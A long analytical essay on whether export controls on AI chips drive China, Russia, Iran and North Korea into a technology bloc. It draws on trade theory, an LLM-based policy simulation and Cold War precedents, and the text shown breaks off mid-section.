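# Whether exclusion from AI supply chains pushes sanctioned states into a technology bloc

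## Who is excluded, from what, and what would count as a bloc

Exclusion from AI supply chains means denying a state advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software or computing services through export controls or sanctions. Export controls prohibit selling a good or technology to certain destinations or users without a licence. The United States applies such controls to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with uneven help from its allies. Analysts disagree about whether this pushes the four states together. Some see them forming a technology bloc, meaning a group of states that supply one another, develop technology together and follow common rules, with less reliance on outsiders. Others think the four deal with one another mainly because few others will deal with them.

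Whether excluded states form a bloc matters for any attempt at a halt regime, meaning an international agreement that forbids building AI beyond a set limit and includes checks that members comply. Such a regime could start with a coalition that includes the countries with the most control over chip production and refuses chips to outsiders until they join. This pressure may work if the outsiders have no other source of chips, but if they respond by supplying one another, the coalition faces a group with its own chips and a shared grievance.

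The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was designed to put a milder form of this pressure on countries outside the four. It placed most of the world in a middle category and gave those governments a reason to adopt US technology standards and protections in exchange for chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supports such a tiered system but opposes drastic limits on every country, partly because other governments would have a strong incentive to boost Chinese chipmaking if it became their only reliable source of chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

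### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Its supply chain has six steps, and a few countries dominate most of them.

To design an AI chip, engineers at a firm such as Nvidia lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, most of it American. The factories that make the chip need specialised tools, above all lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that cutting-edge AI chips require, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors for most leading AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An assembly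 plant joins processor and memory into one package and tests it. Finally, an operator installs thousands of the chips in a data centre, and customers on another continent can rent computing time on them over the internet.

The last step matters for export controls because a firm that rents a chip does not have to import it.

No country controls the whole supply chain. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints. It also cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more. The United States makes up for this with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends its controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In December 2024 the US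 Commerce Department widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin integrated circuit, a category that CSIS interprets as now including effectively every chip on earth.

No ally has a comparable power. The Netherlands and Japan placed licence requirements on chipmaking tools in 2023, which Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security considers a political success in *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025). But she also points out that neither country matched every US measure. For instance, neither prohibited its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

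### Who denies what to whom

The four states are in very different positions. The table lists the main restrictions that affect AI and when each began.

| State | What it cannot freely obtain | Since when | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The most advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking tools; H200-class chips and large amounts of rented computing only under licence | October 2022 for chips and tools; December 2024 for memory; November 2026 for rented computing | United States; the Netherlands and Japan for tools since 2023; Taiwan in part |
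| Russia | AI chips, most other advanced electronics, chipmaking tools | 2014 for military and some dual-use goods; February 2022 for chips and electronics generally | United States, European Union, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others |
| Iran | Nearly all US goods and technology; arms and nuclear or missile goods from any country | 1995 for the US trade embargo; 2006 to 2016, and again from September 2025, for UN sanctions | United States, European Union in part, UN Security Council (Russia and China reject the 2025 return) |
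| North Korea | Nearly all US goods and technology; machinery and electrical equipment, chips included, from any country | 1950 for US restrictions; 2006 for UN sanctions, with machinery added in December 2017 | United States and its allies, UN Security Council |

China's exclusion is partial, and its extent has changed almost every year. In October 2022, US controls barred sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China and required Americans to get a licence to support advanced chipmaking there. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers slightly slower chips, including the H800. The US government judged these nearly as good for training AI models and restricted them too in October 2023. CSIS reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the second rule, to train R1, the model whose release in January 2025 sent US technology shares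 down.

US policy reversed direction in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, put this into law a month later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which made refusal the normal outcome. They now decide case by case whether the H200 and weaker chips can be sent from the United States to users in China. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The presumption of denial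 still applies to Chinese companies that want the same chips for sites outside China, and to buyers in Russia, Iran and North Korea.

On the application form, the seller has to list any remote users of the chips who are based in Russia, Iran, North Korea or a few other states, or whose parent companies are. US officials evidently think a data centre in China could rent American computing power to users in Russia, Iran or North Korea, which is directly relevant to whether the four countries form a bloc.

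China's shortage of Nvidia chips in 2026 is partly Beijing's own doing. Jackson Mariani, an analyst at the Scowcroft Group, a Washington advisory firm, notes in *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a 2026 brief, that the Chinese government restricted imports of the H200 to protect its own chip industry. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, described China as "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing's reluctance may still be a delayed effect of the earlier denial, since a government that has lost access once has reason to distrust a renewed offer, but industrial policy would also explain it.

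The United States tightened its restrictions again in November 2026, this time on data centres. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese firms had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt. Data centres that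 already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. US-owned companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt. The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US control system. A coalition that enforced a halt by denying chips would probably need to put similar pressure on third parties.

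How much of the November rule is new is disputed. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau maintains that its older controls already covered a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it advises firms that read those controls more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about past deals "contestable" and fairly describes the whole period since 2022 as an expansion "in fits and starts". Because the controls have changed over time, any study of how exclusion affects China has to specify which year's controls it means.

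Restrictions on the other three states have been steadier. Russia lost access to some Western military and dual-use technology after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and to advanced electronics in general after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Mariani puts the fall in EU exports to Russia under the controls at 54% relative to 2021, so the measures are severe but much trade continues. Iran and North Korea have been under near-total US restrictions for decades, since long before AI chips were considered strategic goods. The United States also uses secondary sanctions, which penalize firms or banks in third countries that deal with a sanctioned party, so the restrictions reach beyond the countries that formally impose them.

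Of the four states, only China can make AI chips in quantity. For the foreseeable future, a bloc in AI hardware would therefore consist of one supplier and three customers. China also has the most to lose in its trade with the West.

### Four levels of integration

Much of the disagreement about whether sanctioned states form a bloc comes from people pointing to different degrees of cooperation. It helps to separate four levels.

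1. Passing on Western goods. A company in one state buys Western products and resells them to another that cannot buy them directly. After 2022, traders in Hong Kong resold Western-made chips to Russian buyers. When the seller sends goods through a third country to hide or change their final destination, the practice goes by the name of transshipment.
2. Selling one's own technology. Iran supplied Russia with drones of its own design for the war in Ukraine.
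3. Producing or developing jointly. Russia later built Iranian-designed drones at a factory in Tatarstan, with Iranian help.
4. Holding common rules and positions. The clearest example comes from the other side of the Cold War: CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls against communist countries from 1949 to 1994. Two young organisations now invite the same comparison, the US-led supply chain coalition Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

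Reselling Western goods is weak evidence of a bloc, because buyer and reseller both still depend on Western factories and a bank worried about sanctions can end the arrangement. Sales of domestically made technology matter more to a halt regime, because threatening to withhold Nvidia's chips is less effective once Huawei can supply the buyer instead. Joint development costs money and exposes secrets, so governments tend to reserve it for partners they expect to keep. Common rules and positions would let the excluded states bargain over a halt, or refuse one, as a group.

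States do not have to reach these levels in order. Two governments can vote alike at the United Nations and trade almost nothing. Cooperation in one field also does not carry over to another. A joint drone factory is real integration, but it gives neither partner a source of AI chips. A technology bloc in the full sense would need substantial activity at the upper three levels, in technologies that matter for AI, and a falling share of supplies from outside.

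### What is in dispute

Three questions follow. How far does a bloc exist? How much of it did exclusion cause? And would it resist joining a halt?

Causation is the hardest of them to settle. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to the broad Western controls and also created Russia's need for drones and shells, so either could explain a rise in Russian trade with Iran after 2022. Shared exclusion is also not enough by itself to create a bloc. The US list of arms-embargoed countries used to control AI chips has 22 members by the count in The Vanguard USA, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Haiti and Somalia are also on it, but nobody describes them as members of a rival technology bloc. If exclusion does bind states together, it does so only in combination with something else, such as a war, a common opponent or goods worth exchanging.

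Mariani argues that exclusion is creating a rival bloc, or at least a network whose ties will strengthen as controls expand. He expects sanctioned states to cooperate more to blunt the restrictions, and cites Russia's reliance on Iranian drones and on North Korean artillery and troops, with Russian deliveries to Iran in return. He considers China more cautious, but says it sustains the others through finance and trade. He also notes that Beijing has invoked a 2021 "blocking rule" to tell Chinese refiners not to comply with US sanctions on Iranian oil. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine made a related case about an "axis of upheaval" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, though they thought the war in Ukraine had done much to draw the four states together. Mariani's evidence about drones, shells, soldiers and oil shows that sanctioned states will help one another in a war, but it reveals little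 about whether they will cooperate on chips or data centres.

The opposing view is that convenience holds these states together and distrust limits how closely they will cooperate. Bobo Lo, a scholar of Russian foreign policy, made this case about Moscow and Beijing in *Axis of Convenience* (2008), well before the present controls. Events in November 2026 gave it some support. On the day the new data centre rule took effect, Xi Jinping was hosting Trump in Shenzhen, and an impromptu lunch between the two kept Vladimir Putin waiting for a three-way meeting, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* recounts. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule that week, yet the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation with the United States on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Beijing needs to stop the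 "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is its best option for doing so. A summit is weak evidence about long-term alignment, since a government can seek good relations with Washington while preparing to do without it, but Beijing's first response to tighter exclusion was to bargain with the state that imposed it.

Neither position easily explains why Beijing held back on buying H200 chips to make room for its own manufacturers. A China trying to strengthen itself and its partners quickly could have bought as many as Washington allowed, and a China guided by short-term convenience would have had even more reason to. Exclusion may therefore make China more self-reliant without making it a more generous partner. Whether Chinese companies sell their own AI chips to Russia and Iran, and on what terms, would help distinguish these accounts more than evidence about drones would.

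## Theory and simulation: why exclusion might unite states or fail to

A company that loses its preferred supplier can buy from another, make the goods itself or go without. Only buying elsewhere creates a tie to another state, and scholars of economic coercion disagree about how often excluded states do this and how long the ties last. Most of their work concerns banking, ordinary trade and military alliances, so applying it to AI chips involves some guesswork.

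### How exclusion could bind states together

Suppose a Russian bank wants processors for an AI model. If it could buy freely, it would probably choose Nvidia, whose chips are faster and whose software most engineers already know. Under the controls, it has to compare a Chinese chip with a smuggled Nvidia one, which costs more and comes without the manufacturer's support. The controls make the Chinese chip more attractive by worsening the alternative, without improving the chip itself.

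The Chinese supplier gains a captive market. Its customers cannot switch to the industry leader, so it can sell them a weaker product, use the revenue to develop a better one and learn from the faults they find. Chris Stokel-Walker's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes such a market inside China, where the Shanghai start-up Lisuan Tech sells a home-grown gaming processor for about $480, though independent tests put it a stage behind Western designs. He thinks the captive market increasingly includes Russia, but judging by his figures, Russia seems to add little to it. Russian buyers spent 62.7 billion rubles (less than $1 billion) on AI processors in 2025, and most of the cards were still Nvidia's. Huawei alone expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026.

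The supplier's government may gain power over the buyer, which can be more valuable than revenue. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. He argued that trade has a supply effect, which gives a state more of the goods it needs for war, and an influence effect, which lets it hurt a partner by threatening to stop trading. The influence effect is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to replace. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so ending the trade would have badly hurt only Bulgaria. Economists rarely cited the book for decades, but Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* (2026), credits it with founding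 geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade for strategic advantage.

On Hirschman's reasoning, US controls increase Beijing's influence over Russia and Iran without Beijing giving anything up. The controls leave both countries with fewer alternatives to Chinese technology, which makes a Chinese threat to withhold it more powerful.

Excluded states also have an opponent in common. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace that opponent's power to the few hubs through which global networks for money, data and goods tend to run. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and may also be able to cut adversaries off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging network that most banks use for international payments.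 The chip industry has comparable hubs in ASML and TSMC, although a lithography machine would be much harder for a rival to copy than a messaging system.

Farrell and Newman expect states that fear this treatment to cut themselves off from a network, reshape it or turn it against the states that control it. After Western governments threatened in 2014 to exclude Russian banks from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said sanctions were making countries and "regional groups" look for protection from outside pressure. Russia later took an interest in a payment system for the Eurasian Economic Union, a group of post-Soviet states. A payment network becomes more useful as more states join it, so excluded states have a reason to build one together. Chips offer less of this benefit. A Russian data centre does not run faster when Iran buys the same processors, although a larger group of users does attract more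 programmers to a chip's software.

The last mechanism is sunk cost. Programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on Nvidia's own software, so a buyer that moves to Huawei has to adapt its programs, retrain its engineers and install compatible networking equipment. If the United States later lifted its controls, the buyer would have to pay again to switch back. An emergency purchase can therefore tie the buyer to Huawei even after the emergency ends. This could weaken a halt regime more than the other mechanisms would, because the excluded states would no longer value a coalition's offer to restore access to Western chips as highly.

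Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East, a think tank, believes these pressures are already having the expected effect. She writes that restricted countries "commonly find alternative partners in each other" and gives China and Iran as her example, citing a joint trade promotion centre and a new Beijing branch of an Iranian innovation agency. Offices like these show that the two governments want to exchange technology, but not how much they exchange.

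Farrell and Newman are more cautious, and say their theory makes no precise predictions about how rivals will respond. In one of their examples, the United States decided to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and the Chinese government then reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers and gave more priority to making chips at home. This example points away from a bloc, because a state with China's industrial base can respond to exclusion without partners. Farrell and Newman also think the United States would lose its hold on global networks faster if its European allies turned away than if Russia or China did, since the Europeans control important hubs or could build their own.

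### The supplier's choice

A company that sells to a sanctioned state risks its business with the West, because the United States may impose secondary sanctions on it. A simple model shows how exclusion can change the company's decision. The company sells if

G > pW

where G is its gain from the sale, p is the chance of punishment and W is the Western business that punishment would cost it. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real company.

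Suppose a supplier would gain $0.5 billion (G) from selling to a sanctioned state, with a 5% chance (p) of losing its Western business (W) as a result. If W is $40 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion, so the supplier refuses. If the United States then places export controls on the supplier too, and W shrinks to $8 billion, the expected loss falls to $0.4 billion and the supplier sells. The supplier switches from refusing to selling when W falls below G/p, or $10 billion.

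| Western business at risk (W) | Expected loss at p = 5% (pW) | Supplier's choice | Chance of punishment needed to deter the sale (G/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | $2bn | Refuses | More than 1.25% |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | Indifferent | More than 5% |
| $8bn | $0.4bn | Sells | More than 6.25% |
| $2bn | $0.1bn | Sells | More than 25% |

The buyer stays the same in this example, but the supplier changes its decision because its own exclusion has left it with less to lose. The last column shows that as W falls, the United States has to catch and punish a growing share of sales to deter the supplier. Once the supplier has no Western business left, the threat of losing it has no effect.

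The model leaves out several factors. It treats G as fixed, but a supplier with more orders than chips gains only the difference between the sanctioned buyer's offer and the next customer's. For Huawei, which already has large orders from Chinese internet companies, that difference may be small or negative. W should include business the supplier hopes to win back as well as its current business, so a company that expects Washington to relax its controls will be more careful than its current sales suggest. Governments also intervene. Beijing can forbid a profitable sale to protect its relations with Washington, or order an unprofitable one and cover the loss. A sale also needs a bank to handle the payment, and the bank may refuse because it has much more Western business to lose than the manufacturer does.

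The chance of punishment also varies between suppliers, and this has large effects in practice. *Busted Sanctions* (Early, 2015) covers 96 cases of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002 to find out which third countries undermined them and why. Help came in two forms. In the first, companies traded with a sanctioned state because sanctions had made the trade lucrative, and their governments protected the business. In the second, which was much rarer, a government gave the sanctioned state aid because it wanted the sanctions to fail. Trade came mostly from large, open economies near the target that already did business with it. US allies were also far more likely than other countries to supply the target through trade.

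Early attributes this last finding to the political cover that an alliance provides. In the model, an ally with $40 billion of Western business at stake may still sell because it thinks the chance of punishment is only 1%, which makes its expected loss $0.4 billion.

His main example is the United Arab Emirates, whose trade with Iran under US sanctions grew faster after it became a US military ally in 1994. In 2012, after the European Union blocked Iran's access to SWIFT, Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira. Iranians used the lira to buy gold, and couriers carried it to Dubai in hand luggage, within the legal limit of 50 kilograms per visit. Turkish gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Turkey and the UAE were both friendly with the United States, and neither was under sanctions. The states that help an excluded country most may therefore have no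 interest in forming a bloc with it.

This kind of trade can also shrink when it is no longer profitable. Early finds that changes in US policy from 2006 to 2013 began to curb evasion through the UAE and other countries, as the model would predict when the chance of punishment rises.

Aid is a better sign of political commitment, but Early expects it only when the helper has a strong political motive, money to spare and no workable way to help through trade. Soviet support for Cuba met all three conditions. China's help for Cuba after the Cold War fit them less well, because Beijing combined aid with ordinary trade. Russia can pay for chips, so Early's theory suggests that Chinese companies would sell to it at a profit and the Chinese government would give it little. North Korea would be more likely to receive aid because it has much less to spend.

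Early's findings apply better to reselling chips than to making them. Traders in many countries can resell Nvidia chips, much as they resold gold. But very few companies can design and make their own AI chips, and the commercial opportunism Early describes cannot quickly create another such company.

### Dependence, theft and competition for chips

Besides fear of punishment, Hirschman's influence effect gives the weaker partner a reason to hold back, because each purchase makes it easier to coerce. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the Washington non-profit C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Moscow would prefer to build a "parallel technology bloc" with Beijing. But he expects closer ties to favour China and the Kremlin to resist a total surrender of sovereignty. To keep a choice of suppliers, a state in that position might buy Chinese chips while also paying extra for smuggled Western ones and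 subsidising weak domestic ones. Its Chinese purchases would look like integration in the trade figures, even though its government was trying to limit them.

Joint development also carries a risk for the stronger partner, because it means showing the other side designs, production methods or source code, and a partner that learns enough can become a competitor. Companies in rich countries manage this risk partly through contracts and courts. A Chinese company has less reason to trust a Russian or Iranian court in a dispute with a state-owned firm, and a partner already under heavy sanctions has little to fear from being caught copying. Selling finished chips reveals much less than sharing designs, so excluded states would probably cooperate more on sales than on joint development.

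A shortage of chips is a further obstacle, and exclusion makes it worse. Denying chips to Russia makes a bloc more attractive by increasing Russian demand for Chinese chips, but denying chipmaking tools to China limits how many it can make. If both measures are effective, Russian buyers end up competing with Chinese companies for the same processors, and a Chinese government that cares about its own AI industry will probably serve Chinese companies first. Denying China tools therefore delays a bloc in AI hardware for as long as it keeps Chinese output low.

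### Dividing the excluded

Outsiders can also try to keep such a group apart, which political scientists call a wedge strategy. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford, 2011) argues that the wedge strategies likely to have significant effects use selective accommodation, in which the divider offers concessions to one potential opponent to keep it away from another. Its cases come from the eve of the Second World War. Britain courted Italy, which stayed neutral until it joined Germany in June 1940. Germany courted the Soviet Union, and the pact they signed in August 1939 kept Moscow out of the coalition against Hitler for almost two years.

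Treating all excluded states alike gives each of them the same grievance and none of them a reason to leave the group. At an event held by the US research organisation CNA (2022), Crawford said a government should first identify its main adversary and the state it wants to shift, then ask how much harder the adversary would be to influence if the second state moved closer to it.

If China agreed not to supply AI chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea, they would be left with little besides smuggling. But Washington wants to slow China's AI development more than any other state's, and any concession large enough to win over Beijing might seem too dangerous to Washington. Winning over Russia would be less risky in terms of AI, but it would also achieve less.

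The decision to allow H200 sales to China resembled selective accommodation, whatever Washington's motives, because it gave China better terms than the other three. Crawford (2022) argues in *The Power to Divide* that accommodation works best when it is credible. Beijing's limits on H200 imports may reflect distrust of the offer, but industrial policy would also explain them, so they are not a clean test of the theory. Crawford also argues that a divider's own alliances can get in the way. A US bargain with Beijing over chips could alarm Taiwan or Japan, whose cooperation the controls require.

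Another political scientist, Izumikawa, disputes Crawford's view that coercion strengthens the ties between enemies, citing historical cases to the contrary. In his account, governments usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when a target state's alignment seems to threaten them gravely. Pressure might divide partners if the weaker one needs more help, the stronger one gives less than it asks for, and they quarrel. Some historians think US pressure contributed to the split between China and the Soviet Union in this way. If they are right, exclusion could cause friction between Russia and China if Chinese chips were scarce, depending on how much Russia asked for and how much China could spare.

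### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if trade in advanced technology among the four states has grown since 2022, that would not show that exclusion caused the growth, because several other developments also encouraged such trade.

One is the war in Ukraine, since Russia would have bought more electronics for missiles and drones from any willing seller, with or without export controls.

Russia's turn to China predates the controls on AI chips and would probably have continued without them. It gathered pace in 2014, the year the two countries signed a large gas contract, and was partly a response to Western sanctions over Crimea. Researchers studying the chip controls should therefore treat the trend since 2014 as background, while those studying sanctions in general should count part of it as an effect.

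China's drive for self-reliance also predates the first broad chip controls. Beijing announced Made in China 2025, its plan to upgrade domestic industry, seven years before them, in 2015. Mishel Kondi, another analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that it would be a mistake to see China's strategy as a response to export controls. Her view is compatible with Farrell and Newman's account of ZTE, since Beijing may have set the goal for its own reasons, and the treatment of ZTE may then have persuaded officials and companies to spend more on reaching it. In that case exclusion sped up an existing policy, but it is very hard to measure by how much, since nobody can observe a China that kept full access to Western chips.

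Price also pushes Russia towards Chinese computing equipment. Maggard agrees that sanctions do so, but he doubts that Russia could afford to expand its computing capacity with Western products alone. Its arms industry can pay for Western chips in individual weapons, but its civilian technology companies cannot afford them. A poor country that borders China might buy Chinese chips even without export controls, although the controls do raise the price of Western chips in Russia, because smugglers charge a premium.

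Washington excludes states it already regards as hostile, and these states have reasons to cooperate with one another anyway. Because of this selection problem, a simple comparison of excluded countries with others will overstate the effect of exclusion.

Comparing different goods sold between the same two countries gives a better estimate. Suppose Chinese sales to Russia of electronics under Western control rose by 60%, while sales of similar uncontrolled electronics rose by 40%. Russia's general turn to China would affect both groups, so the controls might account for the difference of 20 percentage points. This estimate would still be uncertain, because Western governments chose to control the parts that Russian weapons need most, and wartime demand for those parts would have risen faster even without the controls.

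### A simulation of the 2022 controls

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well language models predict a policy's effects on governments, companies and other groups. In one case study, two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, played 13 actors affected by the US chip controls of October 2022. The actors included the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI developers from both countries, and third parties such as TSMC, Taiwan, the European Union and India. Each had a profile based on public records, covering its aims, the limits it would not cross and its past behaviour.

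The actors first argued for ten rounds about whether to expand, adjust or keep the controls. They rarely changed position. DeepSeek's actors did so on 1 of 370 occasions and Qwen's on 13 of 390. The actors divided more by interest than by nationality. Companies on both sides wanted looser controls, while the US political actors wanted tighter ones. The actor playing China's government preferred to keep the controls, because they justified its campaign for self-reliance.

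The researchers then asked each actor to name the step it would take alone and to propose joint projects to partners, who could accept, reject or make a counteroffer. Over six rounds the actors formed 77 coalitions. None of them included both a US actor and a Chinese one, and the third parties sided with the West. The Western projects included a factory in Arizona that would not serve China, and the Chinese projects included a $50 billion national chip fund.

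In another run, the instructions required each actor to include a rival, and 37 of the 72 coalitions included actors from both the US and Chinese sides. The actors agreed on a class of weaker chips that both sides could trade and verify, joint research on older chip technology, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. They did not bargain over the most advanced chips, which a halt regime would have to cover.

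Le and colleagues call the contrast between the two runs "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding". In an appendix, they go further and treat the US-China line as something the actors prefer. The more cautious interpretation has better support, because changing the prompt was enough to raise the share of coalitions that crossed the line from zero to a majority.

Even if the actors were realistic, the study would show little about a bloc of sanctioned states. Nobody played Russia, Iran or North Korea, so the Chinese coalitions involved only Chinese participants. The third parties chose the West, which counts against the idea that exclusion drives undecided countries towards China. Every run also took the 2022 controls as given, so isolating the effect of exclusion would have required runs with the same actors but no controls.

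There are also good reasons to doubt the simulation's realism. Both models were trained on text written up to about 2024, so their training data probably covered the controls and the divided chip industry that followed, and their outputs may have repeated it. The 77 coalitions come from the same 13 profiles, so they amount to far fewer than 77 independent observations. Simulated actors can also promise $50 billion without having to find the money or persuade a finance ministry.

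The models also did poorly on real policies. In a broader test, the researchers asked them which public actions an actor had taken in response to a law or rule. Neither model scored above 0.25 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both wrong predictions and missed actions. One model asked about all the actors at once predicted who would gain or lose from a policy better than models playing each actor separately. Longer descriptions of the actors' interests made Qwen more accurate and DeepSeek much less so, which suggests that the wording of a profile can matter as much as the actor it describes. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that public records capture lobbying and official statements better than private negotiation, and governments would do most of their bargaining over chip supplies or a halt in private.

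## Historical cases: excluded states that cooperated and fell out

Governments usually bargain over scarce supplies in private, but historians can now read many of their records from the Cold War. Three groups of excluded states worked together on technology in that period: the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies; the Soviet Union and China; and Israel, South Africa and Taiwan. All three partnerships ended, for different reasons.

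The first two groups faced CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) traces its history. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom was never based on a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down its discrimination against the bloc. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, names no target, lets each member decide on its own exports and includes Russia.

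### The Soviet bloc's copy of IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframes (large central computers) that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a more powerful machine without rewriting its software. Soviet industry had little to match this. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, large Soviet enterprises were starting to automate their management and needed common standards for machines, software and codes. In 1966 the Moscow institute that led the Soviet project, headed by the computer designer Sergei Lebedev, issued a report that the museum describes as favourable to IBM's approach.

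Moscow seems to have decided to copy IBM's computers before it had partners. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision around 1964. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Hungary, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia signed a cooperation agreement. Cuba joined later. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* dates the first announcement to 1967 and describes the project as Soviet. If the earlier dates are right, the allies joined a Soviet plan rather than devising a common response to the embargo.

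The result was the Unified System, known by its Russian initials as the ES EVM and also as Ryad ("series"). The partners divided the work by model and by component. East Germany built one of the larger early machines, Czechoslovakia built a smaller one, and Bulgaria specialised in disk and tape drives. Hungary contributed the smallest computer in the range, based on a French design. The partners produced more than 15,000 mainframes over about three decades. They were a technology bloc in a fairly full sense, because they jointly produced a technology that CoCom restricted and built it to a common standard.

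The bloc also followed its opponent's designs. The first Ryad machines went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/370, which later Ryad models copied. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. They judged it backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable technological, political and economic importance. Copying was attractive because a compatible machine could run software that IBM and its customers had already written. However, the bloc's engineers had to wait for each new IBM design before they could start on their own version.

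The Soviet Union's allies could do little to close its technology gap with the West. Lind and Mastanduno point out that it traded mostly with Warsaw Pact companies that were also behind the West and worked to planners' quotas. A manager who stopped production to install new technology risked missing the quota. Soviet chemical plants had similar trouble with equipment they bought legally. In one case, managers made a British supplier rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Excluded states gain less from pooling their resources when they have the same weaknesses.

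Exclusion explains the programme's scale better than its membership. CoCom prevented the bloc from buying IBM mainframes freely, which gave it a strong reason to build its own. With free access to IBM's products, the allies would probably have bought more computers and built fewer. But the political alliance was already two decades old. Comecon, the bloc's economic organisation, dated from 1949, and Moscow could press its members to take part. Even without an embargo, the allies would have wanted common standards.

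The programme declined when its members could buy computers elsewhere. CoCom began dropping licence requirements for civilian computers in 1991, as Gray recounts in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, and Comecon dissolved the same year. Because the embargo weakened and the alliance collapsed at almost the same time, it is hard to say which had kept the programme going.

Users may have found it easier to leave Ryad machines because they could move many of their programs to IBM computers. By the same reasoning, Russian buyers could switch away from Huawei more easily if its chips could run programs written for Nvidia's.

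### China as Moscow's burden

In 1949 American officials hoped that trade would keep China from becoming dependent on the Soviet Union. According to Gray, the National Security Council paper NSC/41 recommended light trade controls that year. It predicted that China would resent Soviet economic exploitation if it could trade with the West and Japan, and that severe restrictions would push it towards Moscow.

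The Korean War ended this policy. By December 1950 the United States had imposed a complete embargo on China, and in January 1952 CoCom's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union. The gap between the two lists became known as the "China differential". A separate committee, ChinCom, administered it from September 1952.

Chinese trade then moved towards the Soviet bloc. A review from the 1950s, reprinted in the *New Statesman*'s *Reviewing politics* (2026), puts the bloc's share of China's foreign trade at a quarter in 1950 and three-quarters in 1953. Exports to China from Britain and Hong Kong fell from $288 million in 1951 to $104 million in 1952.

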